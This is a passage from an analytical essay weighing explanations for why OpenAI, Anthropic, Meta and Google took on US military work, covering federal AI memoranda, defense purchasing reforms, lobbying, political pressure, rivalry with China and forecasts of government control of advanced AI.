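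Internal papers from 2023 and early 2024 could settle the question for OpenAI and Anthropic if they showed executives discussing military policy and electricity together. For the later agreements, the most useful documents would be the notes of the September 2024 meeting, the labs' correspondence with the Department of Energy and the Defense Department, and the scoring sheets officials used to choose developers. If officials gave credit for military work on those sheets, that would be direct evidence of a bargain. The full leases at Portsmouth and Fort Bliss would show whether any duty to the armed forces passes from the developer to a lab that rents space there. Permit records could also help. If reviews of data centers built for Anthropic slowed after its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department while similar projects for its rivals went ahead, the labs would have been right to think that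 they could lose access to power by refusing the military.

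## Federal directives, easier buying and political pressure

Besides offering help with power and land, the government could influence the labs by buying their models, setting the rules for those purchases, and regulating the companies. The claim that the government drew the labs into defense work can mean that it wanted their models, that it made the models easier to sell, or that the labs feared punishment if they refused. There is good evidence for the first two, but much less that fear of punishment influenced any lab in 2024 or 2025.

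### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

President Biden set out the government's demand for AI most fully in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, 12 days before the election. He acknowledged that the latest advances in AI had come "mostly outside of Government" and that private companies held much of the necessary computing power and expertise. He warned that the country risked losing ground to its competitors if agencies did not work with industry to put AI to use.

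Nearly all the instructions were for government agencies. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. Biden wanted faster purchases and a process simple enough for companies "without experienced contracting teams", a description that fits OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Lockheed Martin. Both also had to keep in regular contact with AI companies, defense companies and investors.

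Biden offered the companies easier visas for skilled staff, faster permits for data centers and help against foreign spies. He asked for little in return. The government's AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but only if the developers cooperated. The public text did not require companies to sell to the military or penalize those that refused. A classified annex covered other matters, including adversaries' use of AI.

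The memorandum also called for limits on how agencies used AI, including safeguards for "high impact" uses and a list of prohibited ones. A lab could have pointed to these limits when defending military work to its staff. But the limits were fairly weak. Toh and Ayoub note that an agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and can renew the waiver every year.

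The announcements by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI began 11 days after Biden signed the memorandum. That makes it a more plausible trigger than the election, which came after Meta's announcement. But the memorandum could have affected only the timing, because the partnerships must already have been under way.

The labs had known for a year that a memorandum was coming, because Biden had ordered it in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use 72 days after that order. It could have concluded from the order that the security agencies would soon be buying AI, but when it explained the change, it mentioned a project with DARPA and not the order.

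Demand had been growing since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Toh and Ayoub credit its release with spurring the government's efforts to adapt such models for military use. Demand therefore explains the timing of OpenAI's decision better than causes such as the purchasing reforms of 2016. But this interest did not yet lead to orders, because officials still doubted that the technology was ready.

### From studying models to using them

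In December 2024, while Biden was still president, the Defense Department's CDAO closed Task Force Lima, its study group on generative AI, and launched a successor with the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to Silicon Valley. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* says the successor's job is to speed up the use of advanced AI tools, "to include frontier models", across the department. It would start with trials in the areas the task force had identified, covering both combat and office management. According to Toh and Ayoub, the cell's responsibilities include weapons development, command systems, intelligence and administration.

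The cell gave the labs a buyer with a specific interest in their products, but it gave the department no new power over them. Officials seem to have thought they still had to win suppliers over. After a discussion with technology companies that month, CDAO reported that leaders had recognized how much "early and recurring revenue" mattered to companies new to defense, and how much those companies wanted a clearer and more efficient process. Officials would have had less reason to worry about cash flow if they had expected companies to sell to the department because they were afraid.

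### Trump's orders and the purchasing memos

Donald Trump signed his first major AI order of the new term, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), on 23 January 2025. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to undo actions taken under Biden's 2023 order that conflicted with that policy. It also called for an action plan within 180 days and revised purchasing memos within 60. It did not mention the Defense Department or instruct any agency to buy AI.

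Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required AI developers to disclose the results of safety tests. This gave companies some freedom, but labs benefited whether or not they worked for the military.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, issued the revised memos on 3 April. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave the 24 largest departments and agencies 180 days to publish plans for overcoming obstacles to the use of AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow progress largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

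The companion memo on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directed agencies to favor American AI where the law allowed, avoid depending on one supplier, and look for companies that had "not previously considered working with the Executive Branch". It also required contracts to bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's private data without the agency's consent, a condition that a lab might dislike.

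These memos have little to do with the labs' turn toward defense work. Both exempt national security systems, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes, and the purchasing memo also excludes the intelligence agencies. Its rules applied to contracts advertised from about the start of October 2025, 11 weeks after CDAO's last awards to the labs. The memos are more relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's $1 offers to civilian agencies that August.

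The AI Action Plan was due by 22 July, eight days after those last awards. Trump issued it that month, along with an order against what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. His January order had already called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the new one applied that idea to the language models agencies buy. A company could now lose federal sales because officials disliked how its model answered political questions. Of all the documents, this order came closest to threatening the labs, but over the content of their models, not their willingness to work for the military. The labs had also already signed with CDAO by then, so the order can't explain why they did.

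### How selling became easier

The Defense Department became easier to sell to over several decades, under presidents of both parties. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the change to the end of the 1970s, when the government began handing more of its technology development to private companies. In the 1990s, President Clinton signed a law requiring the department to look for commercial products before building its own. Ash Carter, President Obama's defense secretary, announced the Defense Innovation Unit in a speech at Stanford in 2015 and put its office less than four miles from Google's headquarters. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Carter wanted contracts signed in months rather than years.

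The unit relied heavily on other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that CDAO later used with the labs. Toh and Ayoub cite figures from Congress's audit office showing that spending on these agreements across the department rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The number of awards more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. This growth spanned Trump's first term and Biden's presidency.

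Most of this money went to the large weapons makers. Congress meant the agreements to attract "nontraditional" contractors, but it defined the term so broadly that these companies frequently qualify. The four labs' agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than 5 percent of what the department spent this way in 2024. The totals are evidence that officials had become used to a faster way of buying, but not that they had already won over Silicon Valley.

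The best evidence on what had kept AI companies away from defense work is a law thesis finished just before they turned toward it. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed 111 people at AI companies and then interviewed 15 senior staff, most of them top executives. About 76 percent of those surveyed had a positive opinion of the Defense Department as an actual or potential customer, and only 8 percent had a negative one. But fewer than 5 percent agreed that competing for and carrying out its contracts was simple, or that the market was easy to enter.

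About 96 percent of respondents also considered it very or extremely important to discuss the problem with the customer before signing a contract. 
Quick awards and funding were that important to 86 percent, and the chance to negotiate intellectual property rights to 83 percent. Other transaction agreements can offer all three. Contributing to national security was very or extremely important to 73 percent, which does not suggest that ethical objections were the main reason the industry stayed away from defense work.

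The participants were not typical of AI companies, though, because they volunteered and more than three-quarters had already done defense work. A company that refuses military customers has little reason to fill in a survey about military contracts. Bowne also worked for the department and told participants so, which may have made them more polite about the department. The thesis is good evidence that paperwork deterred companies that were willing to sell, but it provides very little evidence about a company like OpenAI, which had forbidden defense work.

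Even the preference for flexible contracts is less certain than it looks. While 39 percent of respondents said they would not choose an ordinary contract over an other transaction agreement and 14 percent said they would, nearly half had no opinion. Bowne left this result out of the analysis because many respondents probably did not know enough about the two to compare them.

The buying reforms let the Defense Department sign up the labs quickly once they were willing, because it had a suitable contract ready. But easier buying did not persuade OpenAI or Meta to drop their bans on military use. Meta wrote its ban years after the 2016 reform.

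The second Trump administration took the reforms further. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the department to buy software by default through other transaction agreements or the pitch competitions that often lead to them. That November, when all four labs already had their agreements, he said he was deliberately accepting more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in military operations.

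### Influence from companies on the government

Technology companies and their investors had asked for many of these changes. In 2018 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, appeared before a House committee and praised the Defense Innovation Unit's use of other transaction agreements. The next year, as chair of a board that advises the Defense Department, he recommended using them. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law with support from both parties. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI start-ups while urging the government to spend more on military AI.

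Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told senators in 2023 that the department should become more comfortable with these agreements. The Software in Defense Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument that year. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so both entered a market that older companies had spent years trying to open up.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also analyzed political spending by the nine AI companies whose Defense Department funding it had totaled. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in ten years. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

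Both figures need some caution. The companies were chosen because they had recently succeeded with CDAO, and successful suppliers usually spend more on lobbying as their business grows. Campaign giving also tends to be higher in presidential election years such as 2024 than in midterm years such as 2022. Because the totals combine the labs with other companies, they do not show how much OpenAI or Anthropic spent.

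The sums are also small by defense industry standards. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub, although that covers all subjects, not just defense. Palantir spent $4.4 million, about twice what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about three times as much as in 2020.

In August 2025, AI investors and companies set up Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to slow the spread of AI. Its backers include Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI. A company could support such a fund to avoid regulation without wanting to sell anything to the armed forces.

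Defense lobbying is different, because companies usually do it to win orders or change the buying rules. Fear might also lead a company to hire lobbyists, but a twelvefold increase over ten years looks much more like an effort to win business. The lobbying also complicates the claim that government demand drew the companies in, since some of them had helped create that demand.

### Fear of punishment

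The order in which the labs changed their rules suggests that fear of the government was not their main reason for taking military work. Google and Meta had the most obvious reasons to be afraid before they agreed to it. Both were fighting federal antitrust suits that began during Trump's first term, and the ENFORCE Act also threatened Meta's downloadable models. OpenAI and Anthropic were less exposed to officials at the time, but they changed their rules first.

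Technology leaders courted Trump. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended his inauguration in January 2025, where industry leaders sat in front of the president's cabinet. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, reportedly gave $1 million to the inauguration fund (Dodds, 2025, *Why Silicon Valley is arming up with defense contracts*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also describes large donations from technology companies to Trump's campaign and his White House ballroom.

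Donors may give out of fear, hope or simple support, and it is hard to tell which from the donation alone. Palantir had been selling to the security agencies since 2008, so Karp's gift cannot explain its defense business. For a company the size of Google or Meta, $1 million would be a cheap way to stay on good terms with a president, and far less trouble than changing a policy its staff cared about. The donations suggest that technology companies wanted Trump's favor, but they are poor evidence that the companies took up military work to get it.

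The industry's response to the new administration is easier to see in smaller companies. Prescott Watson, an entrepreneur and investor in green technology, told Dodds that after the election, start-ups working on carbon capture and clean fuels began presenting themselves as essential to national security. Alex Grant, who runs a company that makes magnesium from seawater, said the company did exactly the same work as before but told "a different story".

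The labs may have done something similar when they began to justify their work in terms of American leadership. But Grant was trying to attract customers and investors rather than avoid punishment. He also changed only how he described the company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed what their customers were allowed to do while Biden was still president.

A Google employee and activist who uses the name "Jam" told Dodds that mass layoffs had emboldened Google's leaders to suppress internal critics and pursue military contracts, and that the leaders dropped the pretense much faster once Trump was elected. This is one anonymous opponent's view, but it describes managers who felt free to do what they already wanted rather than afraid of the president.

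In 2026, the administration punished Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen two of its restrictions. Since then, every lab has had good reason to fear a dispute with the Defense Department, but none could have known in 2024 that the government would do this.

### Whether the election caused the turn

Among the labs, only Google changed its rules after Trump's victory, although Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* dates the companies' change of policy to that period.

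Federal policy also changed less than Trump's language suggests. He revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI but did not immediately withdraw the national security memorandum that came out of it. Toh and Ayoub reported in March 2026 that the administration was still considering how to update the memorandum. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell also survived, and its web page now uses the department's new name. When Trump took office, Biden's working group was already due to recommend faster ways of buying AI by 22 May 2025. A Harris administration would probably have made agreements with the labs that year too, perhaps later or with more conditions.

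The larger change was in the checks on military AI. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently tests major weapons from 94 people to 45, according to Quartz. He also pushed for an "AI-first" force, and in 2026 the department insisted that usage policies should not limit lawful military uses. Biden had wanted the labs' models for many of the same purposes, but with more safeguards. The election therefore helps explain the terms of the labs' defense work from 2025 onward much better than why they started it.

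Google's motive is the hardest to determine. It removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance 12 days after Trump signed his January order, which did not require the change. The company may have been trying to please the new president, or it may have been waiting until the change would draw less criticism from Washington. Drafts of the new principles from before the election would be strong evidence against the first explanation, because they would show that Google was planning the change before it knew who would be president.

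## What the companies said about China, and what they did

When the labs explained their defense work, they seldom mentioned money or political pressure. They usually wrote that democracies should lead the world in AI, mostly with China in mind as the rival. That rivalry caused the turn toward defense work if the labs would otherwise have stayed out or moved much later, but it was only a justification if they wanted the work anyway and cited China because the argument was well received in Washington. The executives' sincerity can't show which is true, since an executive can honestly fear China and still sign a contract for the revenue.

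### The reasons each lab gave

OpenAI published its reasons on 24 October 2024, the day of Biden's national security memorandum and nine months after the company dropped its military ban. OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that AI could help "deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". OpenAI did not name China. Its examples were mild: cyber defense with DARPA, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development and, in future, perhaps translation, logistics and reducing harm to civilians. The company also agreed with Biden that more chips, electricity and data centers, all of which it needed itself, were essential to American leadership.

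The company had evidently decided to pursue military customers before it published this argument. It had spent several months developing a procedure for vetting national security partnerships, and a week before publication Lazzaro had reported that the company was already pitching its products to the armed forces.

Meta was the only lab to name China when it changed its rules. Clegg argued that the world would eventually settle on a standard for open AI models, as it had with Android phones, and that China was investing heavily to get ahead. He wrote that military use of Llama would help the American standard win, but didn't explain how. A software company in Brazil choosing between Llama and a Chinese model would care about price and quality, and it is hard to see why Lockheed Martin's use of Llama would sway it.

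In February 2025, Google said it wanted democracies to lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", but did not name China. OpenAI had earlier used nearly the same wording, calling for democracies to lead "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google may have borrowed the sentence, or both companies may have used phrases already common in Washington. Either way, the wording is weak evidence of what Google's executives thought of China.

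Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a fuller explanation the following week. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that large language models were now available from many companies, including Chinese ones. He also said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it could. The point about availability would hold even without a rivalry, because Google's refusal protects nobody if any army can get a good model elsewhere. The appeal to duty depends on a rival, but Hassabis did not say what China or anyone else had done to make Google change its mind.

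When Anthropic first explained its government work, in June 2024, it did not mention a race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later connected that work to national power. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he described what the labs were trying to build as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could control swarms of drones or analyze intelligence. He expected the critical period to fall in 2026 and 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. On that view, a democracy whose armed forces lacked the best AI would soon be in serious trouble. This is a coherent reason to supply the Defense Department, but Anthropic had added its government clause months before the interview.

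### How Altman and Amodei changed their language

In June 2023 Sam Altman told a Beijing conference by video that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). A longer version of the story, Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, adds that he praised China's AI researchers and said that making advanced AI safe would take the best minds from around the world.

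By May 2024, Altman was torn. In a public conversation that month, transcribed in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he placed OpenAI "clearly on the side of the US and our allies". But he also wanted AI to benefit people living under governments that OpenAI disagreed with, and said the company debated this conflict "all the time". He favored a US-led coalition but wanted it open to many countries, and he hoped for an agreement with China on catastrophic risks. When the moderator asked about an AI system that could shoot down piloted North Korean aircraft, Altman said he hoped this would never be OpenAI's decision. By December 2024, OpenAI was working with Anduril on defenses against drones and other aircraft.

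In July, Altman's opinion article for The Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?*, described one future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and another in which authoritarian governments used it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, though he still called for engagement with China on safety. He told Axios (2024) that the democratic world needed to "win". By 2025 he was describing support for the United States and its allies as "an integral part of our mission", in remarks broadcast on KQED's *‘We Have To, and Are Proud To’*.

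OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, between the Beijing speech and the Brookings conversation. By Altman's account, the company was still arguing in May about how to balance loyalty to the United States against helping everyone, so it had allowed military customers before settling that question. This makes it less likely that the rule changed because Altman had changed his mind about China.

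Altman may have changed his message partly because he was addressing different audiences in Beijing and in The Washington Post. An investigation by The New Yorker suggests that he had warned of Chinese competition in private much earlier. According to Landymore's retelling in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, from 2017 onward Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied that he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

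That judgment comes from one unnamed official, and Altman may have believed a rumor. If the account is accurate, he was citing China to ask for public money six years before he publicly praised Chinese researchers. In his later articles, he would then have been returning to an old argument rather than changing his mind.

Amodei had been associated with warnings about racing. In 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The company was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

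In an interview, ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how he had moved from such warnings to supporting export controls. Amodei said the two positions were compatible. If the United States and China are level, he argued, neither can slow down for safety without falling behind. If the United States is two years ahead, it can use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He preferred export controls to faster development because they lengthen the lead without taking time away from safety work. Competition among American companies is different, he said, because one law can bind them all. He doubted that a comparable agreement with China would work, though he thought the government should try.

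Amodei said that he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it", which nobody outside his circle can check. His reasoning reconciles a fear of racing with a wish to lead, but it supports export controls much more directly than military sales, since the United States could keep advanced chips from China without putting Claude on the Defense Department's computers. Current Affairs objects that Amodei warns of AI's terrible power while handing it to "the world's most lethal military machine", and calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic.

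### A rivalry older than the defense turn

American officials worried about Chinese competition long before 2024, so the rivalry can't explain by itself why the labs moved that year. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. By April 2019, the White House had launched a national AI initiative and the Defense Department had released an AI strategy. That month, CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the popular idea of an "AI arms race" was itself creating risks. The first broad controls on chip exports to China followed in 2022. OpenAI kept its ban on military use through all of this, and Meta wrote its own ban in 2023.

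Better Chinese models might explain the labs' turn toward defense work. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir in January 2025, but Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek probably the most capable lab in China "for over a year". People inside the American labs could have been worried by early 2024, when few politicians had heard of the company. This makes the China explanation more plausible for Anthropic's change in June 2024. There is no similar testimony about OpenAI's change in January 2024, when the company spoke of readable rules and a project with DARPA.

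Google's timing best fits a response to Chinese competition. It removed its pledge on weapons within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, and Hassabis mentioned Chinese models when he defended the decision. But a company of Google's size is unlikely to have rewritten its principles that quickly in response to one model. Google may have already prepared the change, and R1 may have made it easier to defend.

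China could also have influenced the labs through Washington. Biden wanted agencies to adopt frontier AI partly because he feared that competitors would overtake the United States. If the labs then responded to the government as they would to any large customer, the rivalry with China was a cause of their turn toward defense work, even if no lab executive cared about it. This explanation fits the partnerships of late 2024 better than it fits OpenAI's first step, which came before the government was buying much.

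### The report on Llama

At first glance, Meta seems to have had a specific reason to act. On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's models. The article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), describes a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting military decisions, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In another paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

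The military value of ChatBIT was doubtful. Its developers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. The developers did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. Meta called the use of its model unauthorized, but its licence had not prevented it.

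Meta was already promoting Llama to the government when the story appeared. On 30 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government" (Meta, 2024). When Heath (2024) asked for details for *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI*, a spokesperson described work with the State Department on problems such as access to safe water, and contact with the Department of Education about student aid. She said that no payment was involved. She also mentioned discussions with other parts of the government, but did not mention any military work.

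In five days, Meta went from discussing water and student aid to naming Lockheed Martin and Anduril as partners. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, doubted that the announcement was a reaction to the Reuters story, and the earnings call supports that view. A Meta director of public policy had given the reporters an interview for the story, so the company had some warning, though it is unclear how much. Even if the partnerships were already arranged, the story may have made Meta's announcement more patriotic in tone.

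Meyer read Clegg's post mainly as an argument for open models, and counted 13 uses of "open source" in it. Members of Congress were responding to the Reuters story by calling for controls that could have stopped Meta from releasing Llama. If Meta's main worry had been Chinese military use, it could have stopped releasing its models for download, but it kept them open and told Reuters that one outdated model was "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing their own as fast as American ones. That reply is reasonable, but it means the Reuters story gave Meta a political problem more than a new security reason to help the armed forces.

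Zuckerberg had also given investors a purely commercial reason to want Llama to become the industry standard. He said on the call that the more widely people adopted it, the more its improvements would "flow back to all of our products". Five days later, Clegg presented the same goal as a matter of global security. Both men could have been right, but Meta would have wanted Llama to be the standard even if China had no AI industry.

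### What the companies gave up

A company's willingness to lose money or allies over China is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than their public statements are. Anthropic has the strongest record. In 2025 it cut off customers under Chinese ownership, giving up revenue for the reason it stated publicly. The strength of this evidence depends on how much those customers were spending.

Such a ban can also protect a lab's own products. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Just Security notes that Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, has identified itself to users as Claude, and that OpenAI and other companies have begun blocking access from China to reduce the risk of copying. OpenAI's block is therefore weak evidence of patriotism, since a company with no interest in geopolitics would still want to stop competitors from copying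 its work.

Amodei's support for export controls also cost Anthropic fairly little at first. In early 2025 he called for a ban on China sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip suited to running models rather than training them. Nvidia would have lost the sales, while Anthropic would have gained from any trouble the ban caused its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's stance on China became riskier for the company when the Trump administration decided to sell advanced chips to China. Amodei likened the plan to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that he had also clashed with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, over regulation. In an essay published that month, he called chips "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", as quoted in Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026). Anthropic kept speaking out after the government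 changed its policy, even though it had a Defense Department agreement to lose, which suggests that it wasn't talking about China only to please the government.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that democracies and AI companies, as well as China, might misuse AI. He would probably have left this out of a sales pitch, since it is an awkward admission for a military supplier.

No other lab has a comparable record. In his 2024 article, Altman asked the government for "clarity" about export controls but did not say whether they should be tighter. This position suited a company that was considering data centers abroad. Google announced no sacrifice when it changed its principles. The following week, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that AI needed international cooperation, because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". A company that only wanted to sound tough on China would be unlikely to say this,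 but the statement did not require Google to give anything up.

Meta came closest to lobbying for open trade, because it wanted to keep publishing models that anyone could download, including people in China. The companies still disagreed in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei called that month for tighter controls on chips and distillation to slow China's open models, while Meta's Zuckerberg argued for making very powerful AI broadly available. Each position also suited the company's business, since Anthropic competes with China's open models and Meta had built its strategy on wide adoption.

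### China as an argument against regulation

Meta had cited foreign competition to oppose regulation before it applied the argument to defense. In March 2024 it told the Commerce Department that a "restrictive approach" to sharing models could let other countries' technology "become the global norm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). Clegg said in an interview that others would fill the vacuum. His November post made much the same argument and extended it to the armed forces.

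OpenAI made a similar argument from history in *AI in America* (2025), published a week before Trump's inauguration. It cited an 1865 British law that required someone to carry a red flag ahead of every car and limited cars to four miles an hour. The United States took a lighter approach, OpenAI wrote, and gained a great industry and, as the First World War approached, "national security benefits". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* had already described an undertone in Altman's July 2024 article that the government should trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

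This doesn't prove that either company was insincere. Someone who truly believed that China might win would also object to rules that slowed American labs. A company's sincerity would be clearer if the same belief led it to accept rules it would otherwise have avoided.

Amodei comes closest to meeting that standard. He told ChinaTalk that the usual objection to American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, was "absolutely correct". He concluded that the United States should hold China back so that it could adopt safety measures at home without falling behind. In July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing, which would apply to Anthropic as well. Testing might burden larger rivals more than Anthropic, so this too could serve the company's interests, but calling for it is the opposite of citing China to avoid regulation.

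### Conviction or pretext

Of the labs, Anthropic has the strongest claim to have meant what it said about China. Amodei explained in detail why an American lead would make AI safer, held to that view when the president's policy changed, and drew conclusions from it that most of the industry disliked. Anthropic also turned away Chinese-owned customers. But this doesn't show that China caused its move into defense. The company's first public examples of government work included fighting human trafficking and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy, and Amodei had other reasons to want a close relationship with the state. Fear of China probably made the decision easier and then helped keep Anthropic in defense work when those contracts were a small part of its revenue.

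The case that competition with China was a pretext is strongest for Meta. The company first used the argument to defend open models, then extended it to military use when Congress threatened those models. Meta may well have believed the argument, but almost everything it did in the name of competing with China was something it already wanted to do for commercial reasons.

OpenAI also appears to have justified its first step only after taking it. The company didn't mention China when it changed its rule in January 2024 or when it set out its principles that October. When Altman did discuss China, he tied the subject to requests for data centers and power plants. The New Yorker's account of 2017 adds to the suspicion, though an idea from that year is poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed seven years later. The magazine also reports that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder, considered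 starting a bidding war for the company's technology among world powers including China and Russia. Leaders who thought that democracies had to control AI would not have considered that for long. OpenAI told the magazine that nobody took such a plan seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, but The New Yorker says that documents from the time show it was real.

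Outside policy statements, people in the industry talked more about money. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) quotes investors, an AI executive and a former defense official on why companies were seeking military work. They mention revenue, long contracts and a friendlier political climate, but none of them cites China. Sheera Frenkel told KQED that senior executives at Meta and Google had said plainly that they were jealous of Palantir's government contracts and wished they had got in sooner. Executives may emphasize money to reporters because it sounds candid, just as they emphasize patriotism to officials.

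Google is the hardest company to classify. Its post seems formulaic, and it made no visible sacrifice. But Hassabis was more candid than most in his explanation, admitting that part of the reason was that other people now had the technology. Google's managers had also wanted more defense work since at least 2019, when Chinese AI was much weaker. The rivalry with China is therefore more likely to have made that work less embarrassing to pursue than to have made them want it.

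## The expectation that governments would take control of advanced AI

A lab's leaders might take defense work because they think the state will end up controlling their technology whatever they do. They might reason that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, could decide a war, no government would leave it entirely to a private company. Officials would regulate the lab, direct its work or take it over. The lab's leaders could not prevent this, but they might influence how it happened. Officials who had worked with a lab for years might consult its engineers, leave its managers in place and pay a fair price. They would have less reason to do so for a company that had always refused to help them. On this view, even a small, unprofitable defense contract is worth having because it helps build a working relationship with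 officials.

Several well-known texts from 2024 and 2025 present AGI as a matter for the national security state. It is much harder to find a published argument that a lab should therefore become a military supplier early, which is the step that would explain the turn toward defense work.

### What people outside the labs wrote

The fullest forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He found it absurd that the government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, on its own. He thought the labs might join a national effort more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the one Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the Defense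 Department, and did not expect soldiers to seize the data centers.

If state control of advanced AI began with defense contracts, a lab that signed one could be preparing for a government takeover, already taking part in it, or only interested in the money. Its motive could not be inferred from the contract alone.

Aschenbrenner was working at OpenAI when it dropped its ban on military use, so his essay may reflect what people there were saying. But his account of his time there suggests that the company's managers did not share his outlook. He has said that OpenAI reprimanded him after he sent board members a memo warning that foreign spies could steal its secrets, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing.

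In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The plan was closer to a very large purchase than to the secret government laboratories the comparison suggests. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating for government orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first. The labs would stay private and receive public money. An executive who expected this kind of government involvement had a commercial reason to be on good terms with the Defense Department.

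Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a program in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argued that China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed, and might sabotage the project or start a wider conflict. They expected a standoff in which each country could disrupt any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and wanted governments to track advanced chips and protect the models from theft. These policies still gave the state a large role, but a lab could comply with them without selling anything to the armed forces.

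Four of these writers could gain if people believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power, though they may have taken on their roles because they already believed it. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, also advised Palantir's chief executive. Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised xAI. Wang was at the time running Scale AI, the contractor adapting Llama for national security teams, and he joined Meta a few months later. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

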